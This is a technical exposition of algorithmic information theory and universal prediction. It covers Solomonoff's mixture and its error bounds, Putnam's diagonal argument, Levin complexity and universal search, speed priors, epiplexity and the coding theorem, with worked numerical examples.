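To turn this into a statement about predictions, one needs a way to score them. The log loss of a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that actually came. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, a probability of 1/4 costs two, and a certainty that comes true costs nothing. Because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply, the total loss of ν on x is −log ν(x), which is also the length of the codeword for x in the code that matches ν. The regret of M relative to ν, meaning the extra loss that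 M suffers on the same data, is therefore

−log M(x) + log ν(x) ≤ −log w(ν).

If a forecasting method has weight 2^−20, M's total loss is at most 20 bits more than the method's, however long the sequence is. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that this holds on every individual sequence, with no assumption about where the sequence comes from. M may still predict badly if the method does.

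### Sequences that follow a rule

Now suppose that some program of L bits prints the whole sequence. Then M(x) is at least 2^−L for every initial stretch x, since that program alone contributes that much, and the total log loss of M is at most L bits. Write p_t for the probability that M gives to the correct symbol at step t. The rest, 1 − p_t, is the probability on a wrong symbol or on no symbol at all. For any probability p, 1 − p is at most −ln p, and so

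Σ (1 − p_t) ≤ Σ −ln p_t = −ln M(x) ≤ L·ln 2.

The bound is tightest for the shortest program that generates the sequence, whose length is the monotone complexity Km. A 20-bit program gives a bound of 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9. The probabilities that M assigns to wrong symbols therefore add up to at most about 13.9, however long the sequence runs.

Suppose the sequence is binary and the learner guesses the more probable symbol at each step. Whenever it guesses wrong, it had given the correct symbol a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to its loss. Its total loss is at most 20 bits, so it makes at most 20 wrong guesses, however long the sequence is.

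Not every prediction rule has such a limit. Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, gives a 1 after n zeros the probability 1/(n + 2). These probabilities add up to 13.4 over a million zeros and 20.3 over a billion, and the sum grows without limit. Solomonoff recovered Laplace's rule in 1964 when he applied his theory to sequences of independent trials. But M also includes the hypothesis that the sequence is all zeros, so the total probability it gives to a 1 over such a sequence stays finite.

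Levin calculated that M typically gives a 1 after n zeros a probability of around 1/n, as Laplace's rule does, within a factor of order log² n. That factor is enough to make the sum of these probabilities over all n finite. To print n zeros and then a 1, a program has to specify n, which takes about log n bits for most values of n. Some numbers take far fewer bits than others of similar size, so M gives a 1 a higher probability after exactly 2^20 zeros than after most nearby numbers of zeros. Levin warns against applying the 1/n figure to sunrises. After 10,000 years of daily sunrises, the chance that the Sun won't rise tomorrow would be about 1 in 3,650,000 only if we knew nothing else about the Sun.

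### Random sources

If the source is random, even a predictor that knows it exactly will guess wrong some of the time, so the fair comparison is between the probabilities. Let μ be the true source, for example a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Solomonoff's convergence theorem of 1978 limits how far M's probabilities can be from those of μ. For binary sequences, it takes the difference between the two probabilities of a 1 at each step, squares it, and adds up the expected values:

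Σ E[(M(1 | past) − μ(1 | past))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2)·K(μ).

The proof uses dominance to bound M's log loss. If M gives μ the weight 2^−K(μ), its expected regret relative to μ is at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ)·ln 2 in natural logarithms. The expected extra loss at each step is the relative entropy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. By a known inequality, this is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities. Summing over all steps and dividing by two gives the theorem's bound of K(μ)·ln 2 / 2 on the expected total squared difference.

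For a source of 20 bits, the bound is 6.9. An error of 0.1 in a probability contributes 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of steps on which M is off by 0.1 or more is at most 693. For errors of 0.01 or more, the limit is about 69,000 steps. Since the sum is finite, the differences shrink to zero with probability 1. Leike and Hutter also cite a result that if a predictor that knows μ makes an expected E wrong guesses, one that uses M makes an expected E plus a number of the order of √E. The excess becomes negligible relative to E as E grows.

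A weaker form of the guarantee holds for some sources that no program can compute, such as a coin whose chance of heads is an uncomputable number. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that, for such a source, the probabilities M assigns to the whole infinite future may fail to converge to the true ones, but M's predictions for the near future still become accurate on average.

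### When the errors come

All these bounds limit the total error but not how late errors can come. For example, a sequence might consist of zeros for the first 10^(10^10) symbols and ones after that. A short program can generate it, because the number of zeros is short to write, so M makes few errors on the sequence overall. But just before the first 1 arrives, M assigns a probability close to 1 to another zero. No computable function of the generating program's length bounds the position of the last serious error, because short programs can produce delays that outgrow any such function.

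A learner also can't work out how much of its allowance remains, because it doesn't know the length of the program behind the sequence. Even after a million correct predictions in a row, it may have used almost none of the 13.9. The theorem therefore allows all of a classifier's errors to fall on the new cases, after training has ended.

Convergence with probability 1 still allows exceptional sequences on which M does not converge. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2018) shows that, for some versions of M, these exceptions include sequences that pass every computable test of randomness.

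M can also fail to learn a simple pattern inside a complicated sequence. Leike and Hutter use an infinite sequence in which every second symbol repeats the one before it, yet M's probability for the repeats does not converge to 1. The first symbols of the pairs follow no computable rule, so no program generates the whole sequence, and the guarantee for computable sequences doesn't apply to the repeats.

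### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer program can have M's guarantee. The argument goes back to a 1963 paper by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it against Carnap's inductive logic. Putnam required a universal method of induction to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Any computable predictor can be used to construct a sequence that it fails to predict. At each step, the next symbol is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The predictor never gives the correct symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit at every step and never converges. But the sequence is computable, because this procedure computes it, and a second predictor that follows the same procedure would get every symbol right.

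For example, Laplace's rule initially gives a 1 a probability of 1/2, so the procedure writes a 1. The rule then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the procedure writes a 0. After one of each, the probability returns to 1/2 and the procedure writes a 1 again. The result is 101010..., a pattern that most people would see within a few symbols but Laplace's rule never learns. The sequence for a more sophisticated predictor would look more complicated, but its program would still consist only of the predictor and a short loop around it. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some sequence hardly more complex than the predictor itself.

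The same construction shows that M is incomputable. If M were computable, the construction would produce a computable sequence whose first t symbols have probability at most 2^−t under M. But because the sequence is computable, dominance keeps this probability above some fixed positive number for every t. These bounds contradict each other once t is large enough.

### Why semimeasures

A mixture over all computable probability measures, leaving out the programs that get stuck, may seem more natural and would also learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff considered it in 1964 and noted that it was incomputable. The difficulty is that no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else.

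The same difficulty arises, in a simpler form, for functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that always give an answer, as f1, f2, f3, .... Then g(n) = f_n(n) + 1 would also be computable and always give an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list, so no program can produce such a list. If the list may also include programs that never answer on some inputs, the contradiction disappears, because g(n) can be undefined wherever f_n(n) is. All programs can be listed by going through every string of bits.

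Levin's semimeasures apply this solution to probability. Having a list requires keeping programs that get stuck partway through a sequence, and some probability is lost through them. The mixture over the whole list, M, is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it belongs to the class it dominates. By contrast, Levin proved that no computable measure dominates all the others.

Sterkenburg doubts that this gains much. M is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any predictor based on a lower semicomputable semimeasure, but this is an odd class, and it is hard to see why it should count as the class of all possible methods. He adds that anyone willing to give up a computable predictor could use the mixture over computable measures, which at least produces proper probabilities. The fact that M can be approximated from below doesn't answer this objection, because a learner predicts with the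 ratio M(xa)/M(x), which can't be approximated that way.

### Predictions that exist only in the limit

As the approximation runs, newly finished programs can raise the estimates of M(xa) and M(x). The estimated prediction, M(xa)/M(x), goes up when the numerator rises and down when only the denominator rises. The predictions are therefore limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right value but may move in either direction on the way.

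Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that no cleverer way of approaching the predictions from below can improve on this. Sterkenburg published a simpler proof in 2019. It resembles Putnam's but needs an extra step, because an approximation from below can confirm that a probability is above 1/2 but never that it is below.

If a program could approach M's predictions from below, we could use it to compute a sequence that M fails to learn. We run the program in parallel on 1, 11, 111 and so on, until the predicted probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2 for one of them. This must happen, because "1 forever" is computable and M learns it. We add a 0 to that sequence, then run the program on the result followed by 1, 11, 111 and so on. A prediction must again exceed 1/2, because a fixed beginning followed by "1 forever" is also computable. We then add another 0 and repeat. This produces a computable sequence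 in which, infinitely often, M gives a 1 more than an even chance just before a 0. That contradicts the guarantee that M learns every computable sequence, so no such program exists.

Other versions of the prior do no better. The rescaled predictions are also only limit-computable. Counting only programs that print forever would remove the leak, but it requires knowing which programs those are. Leike and Hutter show that, for some reference machines, the resulting prior is not even limit-computable. Giving the learner an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can, doesn't help either, because, as Sterkenburg points out, one can repeat the diagonal arguments for predictors that have the same oracle.

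### Stopping early

In practice a learner has to predict before the approximation converges. The usual method is to limit the number of computation steps and use the estimate reached by then. Work that trains neural networks to imitate M does this too.

Suppose a learner using the toy machine has seen a single 0 and wants the probability that the next symbol is 1, whose true value is 30%. The instructions 110 and 111 finish at once, the alternating program takes a minute to print its symbols, and the program for endless zeros takes an hour. The estimate is 17% for the first minute, jumps to 64% when the alternating program prints, and falls to 30% after an hour. A learner that stopped after half an hour would predict 1, although 0 is more likely. It would have no warning of the error, because it can't distinguish a program that is about to print from one that never will.

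A better rule for when to stop does not solve the problem. Nobody can follow an uncomputable rule. A computable rule and the learner together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction produces a simple sequence that this predictor never learns. Sterkenburg also notes, citing Sven Neth, that two approximations may never come to agree, even on data from a computable source.

Solomonoff knew that M is incomputable and did not consider this a defect. He argued that any equally accurate method must also be incomputable, and he wrote in the abstract of a 2006 lecture that incomputability "imposes no limitation at all" on practical prediction. For practical use, he proposed a series of increasingly powerful approximations, which he called resource-bounded probability. He was right that an incomputable ideal can have useful approximations, but Sterkenburg objects that the convergence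 theorem is the reason for taking M as the ideal, and that the theorem does not hold for any approximation that anyone can run.

A weaker guarantee still holds. Dominance holds for any mixture, so if a learner fixes a list of programs that all answer in time and weights them by length, its regret relative to each program is at most that program's length in bits. The learner has no such guarantee for a pattern whose only short programs are too slow to be on the list.

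## Levin complexity and charging for running time

Kolmogorov's and Solomonoff's rules both fail in practice because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. One remedy is to ignore every program that exceeds a time limit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines a complexity of this kind, which measures how far x can be compressed if a program must be able to recover it within a prescribed time. But any such limit is arbitrary. A limit of 1,000 steps excludes a program that takes 1,001 and makes no distinction between one that takes 999 and one that finishes immediately. Leonid Levin instead gave every program some time, with shorter programs getting more.

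### Universal search

In *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, Levin (1973) studied problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check, such as finding a mathematical proof of limited length. He stated without proof, as the paper's second theorem, that every such problem has an algorithm as fast as any other, up to a constant factor plus a term at most polynomial in the length of the problem.

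In a 2021 talk, *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalls that Kolmogorov found this notion of optimality too abstract and was more interested in the paper's other result, that all search problems reduce to a few universal ones. Levin had put off publishing for years, but submitted the paper in 1972, when he was in trouble with the communist authorities and friends advised him to publish while he still could.

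The algorithm extends a familiar trick. Someone who has two methods for a problem and doesn't know which is faster can alternate between them, and will need at most about twice as long as the faster method alone. Universal search does the same with all programs, in unequal shares:

1. Start with k = 1.
2. In phase k, run every self-delimiting program p of at most k bits for 2^(k−|p|) steps, where |p| is the length of p.
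3. Whenever a program halts within its limit, check its output, and stop if it solves the problem.
4. If no program succeeds, increase k by one and start again from the beginning.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's time, and each new phase doubles it. The total number of steps in phase k is at most

Σ 2^(k−|p|) = 2^k · Σ 2^−|p| ≤ 2^k,

because the Kraft inequality limits the last sum to 1. The searcher doesn't have to know beforehand which strings of bits are programs. It can supply a bit only when the machine asks for one, then follow both possibilities with half the time limit each. A version that runs every string of up to k bits separately is slower. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, count k·2^k steps for a phase of that version, which is twenty times as many in phase 20.

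Suppose two programs solve the problem, one with 10 bits that takes 1,000 steps and one with 16 bits that takes 8 steps. The 10-bit program gets 512 steps in phase 19 and 1,024 in phase 20, so it would finish in phase 20. The 16-bit program gets 8 steps in phase 19, so the search finds it first, after a total of at most about a million steps. Restarting the programs in every phase adds little, because phases 1 to 18 together take fewer steps than the limit for phase 19. A 5-bit program that never halts takes at most 1/32 of the steps allowed in each phase, and it can't stop the other programs from running.

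If some program of L bits solves the problem in t steps, universal search finds a solution within 4·2^L·t steps, not counting the time for checking. Levin could call the slowdown a constant factor because L stays the same as the problems get larger, but the constant can be enormous. For a 100-bit program, a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to run 2^100 steps. Silva (2026) proves in *The program is still there* that, under certain conditions, other searches that use only each candidate's score have a similar exponential slowdown.

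Levin doubts that the constants must be so large. He argues that the search needs a reference machine on which programs waste very few bits, because every wasted bit doubles the search time. He suspects that human brains contain something like this, since people broadly agree on what is neat and what is cumbersome, but admits that this is "just a feeling". He considers it an open question whether some algorithm for a universal search problem is so good that no other can beat it tenfold, even on an infinite subset of cases.

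### The logarithm of the search cost

A program of length |p| that needs t steps finishes in the first phase k for which 2^(k−|p|) is at least t, or equivalently k ≥ |p| + log t. Levin complexity is the smallest value of the right-hand side:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log t over all programs p that output x in t steps.

In the example, the 10-bit program scores 10 + 9.97 = 19.97 and the 16-bit program scores 16 + 3 = 19. Rounded up, Kt is the number of the phase in which universal search first produces x, so the search takes about 2^Kt steps. (For this reason Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a version of Kt to measure how difficult test questions are.)

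Levin complexity uses the logarithm of the running time because the computation the search needs is a product, 2^|p| × t, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Adding one bit to a program's length increases that computation as much as doubling its running time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the same search as going through programs in decreasing order of their probability, 2^−|p|, divided by their running time.

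Levin complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program takes at least n steps to print n symbols, so if the running time itself were added, even a string of n zeros would score at least n, and no data would count as simple. With the logarithm, the unavoidable addition is only log n. Slow programs also add little, about 20 bits for a million steps and 40 bits for a trillion.

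The literal program for x gives an upper limit on Kt, as it does for K. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives a limit of n + log n plus a constant for an n-bit string. (Making the program self-delimiting adds about 2 log n.) This makes Kt computable, unlike K. One runs universal search until a program prints x, which must happen because the search eventually runs the literal program for long enough. Any program with a score lower by a full bit would have finished in an earlier phase, so the programs still running can't lower the result by more than one bit. Comparing the programs that finish in the same phase then gives the exact value. The computation can still be impractical, since the search takes about 2^1000 steps for a patternless string of 1,000 bits.

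Kt can be much larger than K. Suppose a 50-bit program prints a certain 1,000-bit string, but only after 2^2000 steps, and no other short program prints it. K is then at most 50. But the 50-bit program has a Kt score of 2,050, while the literal program scores only a little over 1,000. The string's Kt is therefore about the same as that of a random string of the same length.

Levin had a more formal reason for combining length and time in this way. In a 1984 paper, *Randomness Conservation Inequalities*, he states that an algorithm can list all the strings with Kt equal to n in about 2^n steps, and that, up to a constant, no smaller measure has this property. Kt depends on the reference machine slightly more than K does, because simulating another machine takes time as well as program bits. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives the slowdown as a factor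 of order log t, where t is the running time. For a program that runs for a million steps, that is a factor of about 20, which adds a little over 4 bits to Kt.

### Choosing or weighing programs by Kt

To use Kt for learning, one can keep the program with the lowest score. The learner runs universal search and checks whether each program's output begins with the observed data. It takes the best program that passes, lets it run on, and reads off the next symbol. If the data contain errors, the learner can add log t to the two-part code and minimise

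L(H) + L(D | H) + log t.

In the earlier example of 100 labels, the 30-bit rule beat "all yes" by 6.7 bits. It still wins under the new criterion if its running time is less than about a hundred times that of "all yes".

The preferred program can change as a sequence grows, even if both candidates keep predicting correctly. Suppose program A has 20 bits and takes n² steps to print n symbols, while program B has 30 bits and takes n steps. Their scores are 20 + 2 log₂ n and 30 + log₂ n. A is preferred for sequences shorter than 1,024 symbols, and B is preferred for longer ones.

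The other form of the rule keeps all the programs, as Solomonoff's does, but divides each weight by the running time. Filan and colleagues write this prior as

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−|p| / t(p, x),

where the sum is over the minimal programs for x and t(p, x) is the time p takes to print x. The learner predicts from S_Kt just as it would from M. After a million symbols, B has about a thousand times the weight of A. In general, programs that are slower than the fastest ones by an ever-growing factor lose all their influence in the long run.

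### Speed priors

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first prior of this kind in *The Speed Prior* (2002). He objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His prior, S_Fast, can be described as a random process that picks phase k of universal search with probability 2^−k and then writes a program by flipping coins. S_Fast(x) is the probability that this program prints x within the time allowed in that phase.

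Filan and colleagues show that S_Fast gives each program a weight of about 2^−2|p|/t, so length counts twice. A long program is unlikely to come up in the coin flips, and it also needs a later, less probable phase. In the first example, S_Kt gives the 16-bit program about twice the weight of the 10-bit one, but the second length penalty makes S_Fast favor the 10-bit program by a factor of 32.

Both priors put little weight on data that take a long time to compute. Under S_Kt, a program p that needs more than t steps has weight less than 2^−|p|/t, and by the Kraft inequality these weights add up to at most 1/t. For example, all the data that no program can produce within a trillion steps together get at most a trillionth of the total probability.

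The guarantees resemble those for M, but with an extra term for running time. If program A generates the observed sequence, its weight in S_Kt is 2^−20/n², so the learner's total log loss after n symbols is at most 20 + 2 log n bits. On a binary sequence, the learner therefore makes at most 59 wrong guesses in a million symbols, compared with at most 20 for M and 79 for S_Fast. The extra term grows with n, but so slowly that the fraction of wrong guesses goes to zero.

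For random sources, Filan and colleagues prove a bound for S_Kt under the condition that some program can compute the source's probabilities, at least up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of n. The proof uses a weaker kind of dominance, in which S_Kt(x) is at least the true probability of x divided by a polynomial in n instead of a constant. The logarithm of a polynomial grows like log n, and so does the expected regret. If a predictor that knows the source expects to make E wrong guesses, one that uses S_Kt expects at most

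E + 2D + 2√(E·D),

where D is of the order of log n. The constants hidden in D depend on the source.

The same proof doesn't work for S_Fast. A program that prints n fair coin flips usually has to contain them, which takes about n bits, and S_Fast counts those bits twice. The second count adds one bit of regret per symbol, so the bound would allow an error at every step. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast lacks a good guarantee for random sources, but leave the question open.

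However, S_Fast is much easier to compute. The following table shows how the upper bounds on their computing time grow with the length of the data.

| Data | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Any sequence | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| A sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |

The difference comes from long programs that run quickly. After k phases of the search, the weight still missing from S_Fast is at most 2^−k, so seven phases bring it below 1%. For S_Kt, the bound on the missing weight is 2/(k + 1), because there may be many programs just over k bits long that finish almost as soon as the machine has read them. Getting that bound below 1% takes 200 phases, and the last of these may take 2^200 steps.

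Neither prior is computable in polynomial time on all sequences. If either were, Putnam's construction would give a polynomial-time sequence on which the learner gets every symbol wrong, which would contradict the bounds of about log n errors on such sequences.

Vladimir Vovk's earlier proposal, from 1989, avoids this difficulty with limits that the user fixes in advance. Filan and colleagues explain that his predictor runs in polynomial time and learns the sources that stay within those limits, but whatever the limits, it can't learn some slightly slower sources. S_Kt needs no such limits and learns all the polynomial-time sources, but it is far too slow to run.

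### Structure that a limited learner can find

A learner may be unable to find a pattern in practice even when Kt is low. Encryption software uses pseudorandom generators, which are fast programs that stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that appears random to any fast test. Their existence is a standard conjecture in cryptography. Suppose a learner knows the generator but not its 128-bit seed, and sees a million bits of output that took ten million steps to produce. Relative to what the learner knows, Kt is about 151 bits, compared with a million for truly random data. But trying every seed would take about 2^151 steps, which is more than any computer can run.

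Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose measures of information that fit this situation better. They fix a time limit and consider only programs that can compute the probability of any data, and draw random samples, within that limit. Among these they take the program P that minimises the two-part description

|P| + the expected value of −log P(X),

where X is the data. The first term at this minimum is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the amount of structure that a learner with this much time can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to it. For the output of a pseudorandom generator, they prove that the entropy is almost as large as the number of bits, while the epiplexity is close to a small constant.

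Under these definitions, a computation can create information. The output of a deterministic program can exceed its input in Kolmogorov complexity by at most roughly the program's length. But a pseudorandom generator that stretches k random bits to n bits raises the time-bounded entropy by almost n − k. The order of the data also matters, though it has almost no effect on Kolmogorov complexity. Someone who has seen two large primes can predict their product, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it.

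Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. The researchers trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates from a random start. The models learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly and learned a lot of structure. The programs that generate the three data sets are almost identical in length and speed, so neither K nor Kt would explain why the models' results differed so much.

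A further experiment with rule 54 shows why a learner may need a longer program than the one that generated its data. Some models had to predict the final row directly, while others could write out the intermediate rows first. With little computation, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity grew as their budgets increased. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly overtook them, with a much shorter description. Finzi and colleagues think the direct models had learned shortcuts, such as recognising patterns that travel along the row and predicting what happens when they collide. These shortcuts take a longer program than simulating every update but less time, which is the same trade-off as in Kt. The researchers caution that natural data seldom have such a simple source, and that more computation usually reveals more structure in them rather than less.

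These measures depend on the chosen time limit. Searching over all programs is also infeasible, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. They also stress that a large amount of structure may be irrelevant to the task the model is meant for.

### Does nature favour fast programs?

The best argument for penalizing running time is that a learner has to finish its computation. A hypothesis that takes too long to run gives the learner no prediction, however short its program is. The penalty also makes choosing and weighing programs computable, at least in principle, and S_Kt still has a guarantee for every source that is reasonably fast to compute.

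Some defenders go further and treat speed as evidence of truth. An article published by Serious Science calls the speed prior a reasonable way of turning limited resources into prior probabilities. It assumes that a program sampled from the speed prior, or from a prior that the speed prior dominates, computes the whole history of the universe. Levin makes the more modest claim that the short programs behind observed data run about as fast as the process that generated the data. If so, anything that happened in a reasonable time has a reasonably fast explanation.

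The argument from limited resources is about the learner, though, and gives no reason to think that fast programs are more likely to describe the world. Buying a faster computer doesn't make slow explanations more likely to be true. Levin's remark helps only if the reference machine can imitate nature without a large loss of speed, and the assumption about the universe's program takes for granted what the critic doubts. It seems safer to defend the penalty on running time as a way of allocating effort than as a belief about nature.

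How much the running-time penalty distorts a learner's beliefs depends on how the running time grows. A true hypothesis that is a trillion times slower than its rival starts 40 bits behind and catches up once its total log loss is 40 bits lower than the rival's. But if the running time doubles with every symbol, the penalty grows by one bit per symbol, and on a binary sequence a perfect predictor gains only one bit per symbol over coin flipping. A learner that uses S_Kt may therefore never assign high probability to the true program, even if it is only 20 bits long, whereas a learner that uses M would make at most 20 wrong guesses on the same sequence.

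## The three rules applied to the same data

The three rules can make different predictions from the same data. In the following invented case, a learner has observed a short binary sequence, and only five programs on its reference machine print that sequence and then continue. Each program's step count is the number of steps it takes to print the data so far.

| Program | Bits | Steps | Next symbol | Weight by length, in units of 2^−10 | Kt score | Weight by Kt, in units of 2^−20 |
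|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4,096 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 128 |
| C, D and E, each | 10 | 64 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

Kolmogorov's rule keeps A, the shortest program, and predicts 0. Under Solomonoff's rule, A has 4 of the 9 units of weight and the other programs have 5, so the probability of a 1 is 5/9. Keeping only the two shortest programs would still lead to a prediction of 0, because A has twice the weight of B. A 1 becomes more likely than a 0 only when all three 10-bit programs are included.

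Levin's rule selects B, which has the lowest Kt score, and predicts 1. A mixture weighted by 2^−Kt predicts 1 with probability 176/177, because A's long running time cuts its weight to 1/128 of B's. Universal search finds B in phase 13, the 10-bit programs in phase 16 and A in phase 20. A learner that stopped after phase 19 would have found four programs, all predicting 1, and would have no evidence that A exists.

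Selecting one program and weighing them all can also lead to different predictions when both methods use Kt. If A took 25 steps, its score would be about 12.6, and a learner that selects the lowest-scoring program would switch to A and predict 0. The mixture would still give more weight to 1, by 176 units to 164.

If the next symbol is 0, only A survives, and all three rules agree from then on. On that symbol, the length-weighted mixture loses 1.2 bits and the Kt mixture loses 7.5, while a learner that put all its probability on A loses nothing. If the next symbol is 1, the mixtures lose 0.85 and 0.01 bits respectively, and the learner that relied on A has an infinite log loss because it gave that symbol zero probability. B is then both the shortest program left and the one with the lowest Kt score, but the rules may disagree again once B and the 10-bit programs make different predictions.

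### Many long programs imply a short one

In this example, the longer programs together outweighed the shortest one. For programs that halt, Levin's coding theorem rules this out on a large scale, so no string can be probable only because it has a huge number of long programs.

Let m(x) be the probability that the reference machine, fed random bits, prints x and halts. This is the sum of 2^−length over all self-delimiting programs for x. The largest term in the sum is 2^−K(x), so −log m(x) is at most K(x). According to the theorem, K(x) is also at most −log m(x) plus a constant that doesn't depend on x. If 1,024 programs of 30 bits each print x, they contribute 2^−20 in total, so x must also have a program no longer than 20 bits plus the constant. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* points out that this result was not obvious in advance. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*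 credits the theorem to Levin and mentions independent work by Chaitin, who credited N. Pippenger.

The proof in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) treats the interval from 0 to 1 as computer memory. A program approximates m(x) from below for every string x. Each time the estimate for some x passes a new power of two, 2^−k, the program reserves an unused stretch of half that length for x. The stretches for x add up to less than m(x), so the stretches for all strings fit into the interval. The reservations come in no particular order and are permanent, but the program can always find room if it cuts each new stretch from the smallest free piece that is large enough. The longest stretch for x is at least m(x)/4 long, so its position in the interval gives a codeword for x that is at most two bits longer than −log m(x). The theorem's constant covers these two bits and the length of the decoding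 program.

### Beginnings of sequences

A learner that predicts sequences works with the beginnings of outputs instead of finished outputs, and the corresponding quantities are Km(x) and −log M(x). The same proof doesn't work for them. An output that begins with 00 also begins with 0, so the program that produces it counts toward the probability of both. The probabilities of all possible beginnings therefore add up to far more than 1, and the interval is too short to give each beginning a separate stretch.

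Levin conjectured that Km(x) and −log M(x) differ by at most a constant. Péter Gács disproved this in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983). He showed that for any constant, the difference is larger than that constant for infinitely many strings. Day enlarged the known gap in *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (2009). The gap can't be very large, because Levin had already shown that Km(x) is at most −log M(x) + 2 log Km(x), plus a constant. For a string whose shortest program has a million bits, that allows a difference of about 40 bits.

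Strings with a large gap are also rare. If the data come from a computable source, then with probability 1 the gap stays below a constant that depends on the sequence. Hutter (2005) shows in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* that this does not guarantee that Km predicts about as well as M. A prediction is the ratio of two probabilities, M(xa)/M(x), and a small error in the probabilities can become a large error in their ratio. In the five-program example, the shortest program has 8 bits and the total weight corresponds to 6.8 bits, and this gap of 1.2 bits was enough to reverse the prediction.

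K, which is defined by programs that halt, is an even clearer case. By the coding theorem it agrees with −log m up to a constant, but Hutter finds that it fails completely as a predictor. He builds a universal machine on which the shortest program for x followed by 1 is always one bit shorter than the shortest program for x followed by 0. A learner that picks the continuation with the lower K on this machine predicts 1 whatever it has seen.

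Km does better, but it has a problem with symbols that don't occur. Hutter replaces M with 2^−Km and predicts with the ratio. In the example, the shortest program for the data followed by 0 is A, with 8 bits, and the shortest for the data followed by 1 is B, with 9. The ratios are 1 for the symbol 0 and 1/2 for the symbol 1. They add up to 3/2, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 2/3 and 1/3.

If a 20-bit program generates the sequence, the ratio for the correct symbol falls below 1 at most 20 times, since Km never decreases and each of these steps raises it by at least a full bit. M lacks this property because the probability it gives the correct symbol always stays below 1. But a wrong symbol can also have a ratio of 1 at the same step as the correct one, and then the ratios don't tell the learner which to predict. Hutter's bound on the sum of the ratios for wrong symbols is 2^Km, which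 for a sequence with a 500-bit program would allow the learner to be maximally wrong for 2^500 steps. He also proves a bound that grows only like the cube of Km, but its constant factor depends on the reference machine and can be exponentially large.

### One mistake per hypothesis

The exponential comes from the number of programs a learner may have to discard one at a time. Suppose a 20-bit program generates the sequence, and the learner always follows the shortest program that fits. Each mistake may eliminate only the program that made it, and the learner then moves on to the next. By the Kraft inequality, there are at most 2^20 self-delimiting programs of 20 bits or fewer, so the learner makes at most about a million mistakes. A learner that uses M makes at most 20, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight.

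The same counting argument applies to a learner that selects programs by Kt, as long as the true program takes at most a fixed number c of steps per symbol. Every program takes at least one step per symbol, so a program with a better score than the true one can be at most log c bits longer. The limit becomes c·2^20 wrong guesses. If the true program slows down as the sequence grows, longer and longer programs can score better than it, and the argument gives no fixed limit.

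Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove the general result, which also covers random sources. Their learner has a finite or countably infinite list of hypotheses, weighted by 2^−length as in Solomonoff's mixture. The true source has to be on the list and has to be a proper probability measure, but the symbols needn't be independent of one another. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability, summed over the possible symbols. If the true source has K bits, the expected total error is at most

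- K·ln 2 for the mixture of all the hypotheses;
- 21·2^K for the single hypothesis with the shortest two-part code.

For a source of 20 bits, the limits are 13.9 and about 22 million. The 13.9 is twice the limit given earlier for Solomonoff's prior because it counts the error on both symbols. Both limits are finite, so both learners' predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

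One can't improve the exponential bound in general, except for the constant factor. Poland and Hutter show this with an example, described here with 1,024 hypotheses of 10 bits each. Under the true hypothesis, the sequence is all ones. Under each of the others, it switches from ones to zeros at a different step, from 1 to 1,023. At each of these steps, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0, and its description is as short as that of the truth. A learner that compares the best description of each continuation, and then rescales, therefore gives a 0 and a 1 equal probability at all 1,023 steps, for a total error of 511.5. The mixture gives a 0 a probability of 1/1024 at the first step, 1/1023 at the second, and so on up to 1/2 at the last, for a total error of about 1.3.

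Hutter shows that the same situation can arise even for the simplest sequences, given a certain reference machine. On his machine, "zeros forever" and a long series of "zeros, then ones from step t" all have programs of 64 bits. Any program for an ordinary machine also runs on it after a 64-bit prefix, a small overhead by the usual standards of the theory. On a sequence of zeros, the rule based on Km gives 0 and 1 equal scores for 2^64 − 2 steps. The mixture correctly favors 0, because at each step nearly all of the programs predict another zero.

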